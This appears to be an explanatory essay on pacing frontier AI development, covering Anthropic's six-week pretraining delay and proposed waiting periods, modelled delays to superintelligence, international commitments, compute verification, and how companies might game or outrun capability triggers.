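The AI Futures Project favours earlier and stronger action. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed. The group thinks the US government could already require this with little preparation. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group says it would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

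Larsen and Dean describe a measure short of a pause, in which companies would use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities by a factor of about 4.3, and a company whose total compute grows fourfold a year would take just over a year to make up the difference. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to make superintelligence safe, so they would use it to arrange something more lasting.

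An international agreement would need ways to check compliance. IFP describes devices that infer what a data centre is doing from measurements such as its power use, and spot checks that rerun a small sample of its computations. Neither is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. Without it, countries might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. IFP therefore recommends prizes, test equipment and a pilot data centre now, even though governments may never need an agreement.

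### What Anthropic did after meeting its threshold

Anthropic has already met a threshold of this kind, which its safety policy sets at a doubling of the pace of progress. The doubling can be either expected or observed, and Anthropic was relying on expected progress when it said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

Counting expected progress makes sense because measurements are so imprecise. METR's estimate of 2, for example, has a range of 1.3 to 3. If later measurements were as uncertain, a rule that applied as soon as a doubling was plausible would take effect at an estimate of about 1.3, while a rule that waited until a doubling was nearly certain would take effect at about 3.

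On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several measures, which he described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as first steps towards the rules he wants Congress to adopt. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research, a period that could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

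It is unclear how much the threshold had to do with the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He had also argued for slowing down in September, before the company met the threshold. An if-then rule is much easier to check when the company has said in advance exactly what it will do.

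Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can reduce a company's sales without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also achieve its stated purpose, better security and alignment, without postponing dangerous capabilities.

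During the waiting period for a new model, researchers continue to use the previous one, so they lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If they get 80% as much done with the old model as with the new one, they lose 2.8 days of progress during a 14-day wait and 12 days during a 60-day wait. Over ten models, the totals would be 28 and 120 days.

Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models how such a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives. The table compares the paper's results with those of Lifland and of Larsen and Dean.

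| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for a TED-AI and 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for a TED-AI; with a 60-day wait, 126 days for superintelligence |
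| 15% cap on compute for capabilities | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent evidence. The group itself suspects the model is faulty, so the figures are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting exact delays.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, far more than either waiting period would provide. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total at most 84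 days.

A waiting period has the advantage of slowing research more as progress accelerates, so a government doesn't have to predict or measure the acceleration. If a new model arrives every four months, a 60-day wait leaves researchers one model behind half the time. If one arrives every 15 days, they are always about four models behind. The wait also sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, so no more than about six cycles could fit into a year.

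### What governments have agreed to

The main US agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

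Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The US and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a non-binding request for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

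These commitments have fixed deadlines, and none becomes stricter if AI progress speeds up again. The UN's year would end in November 2027, and a superhuman AI researcher could well exist by then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The accord's auditors could still provide the measurements needed for a trigger, if their work covers the pace of research as well as internal controls. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful however fast AI improves.

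Stronger rules would need legislation. Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit, which is the waiting period, is the clearest example of a proposed law whose effect would depend on the pace of progress. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says decisions about pace should be made democratically, not by any one company.

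### How a trigger can fail

Companies can game a trigger if they control the measurements. A company close to a threshold could choose a measure that keeps it below the threshold, or label capabilities research as safety work. It could also avoid a waiting period by releasing many small updates, none of which counts as a new leading model. Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that the wait covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

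Audits and evaluators inside companies would make cheating harder. So would using several indicators, because a company that altered one set of figures to hide its research would have to make the others match. But some decisions would still depend on judgement. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputes over its decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature.

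A trigger can also come too late, especially if AI's ability to do the highest-level research becomes clear only shortly before full automation. Governments therefore need to set the trigger earlier, by as long as the response takes. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year, and a government wants audited compute records in place by the time the pace reaches four times the old rate. If the audits take six months to set up, the trigger has to be at about 2.8 times the old rate. If they take a year, it has to be at twice the old rate, which METR thinks Anthropic has already reached. Governments shouldn't wait for a trigger to start on measures that take longer to prepare, such as verification technology.

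Pacing would also delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slower pace could mean similar losses for other families. IFP replies that companies could use the compute diverted from research to give more people access to existing AI. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Wider access would help with anything today's models can do, but not with a cure that needs a better model.

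The hardest problem is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to rivals. Scientific American quotes one critic of an earlier Anthropic proposal as saying that "Elon Musk would never slow down." It also reports that some sceptics saw the proposal as business strategy, because it came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. A law that applied to every US company would solve the problem of rivals and make Anthropic's motives matter less.

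Larsen and Dean's cap wouldn't bind China, and the one-year delay they expect from it is longer than the US lead, which IFP puts at about eight months. IFP thinks that tighter chip controls, and stopping Chinese companies from training on the output of US models, could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Part of that estimate comes from US industry, which has an interest in such controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is more plausible for a waiting period of a few months than for a cap that causes a year's delay. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any likely US lead, so his group's plan depends on an agreement with China.
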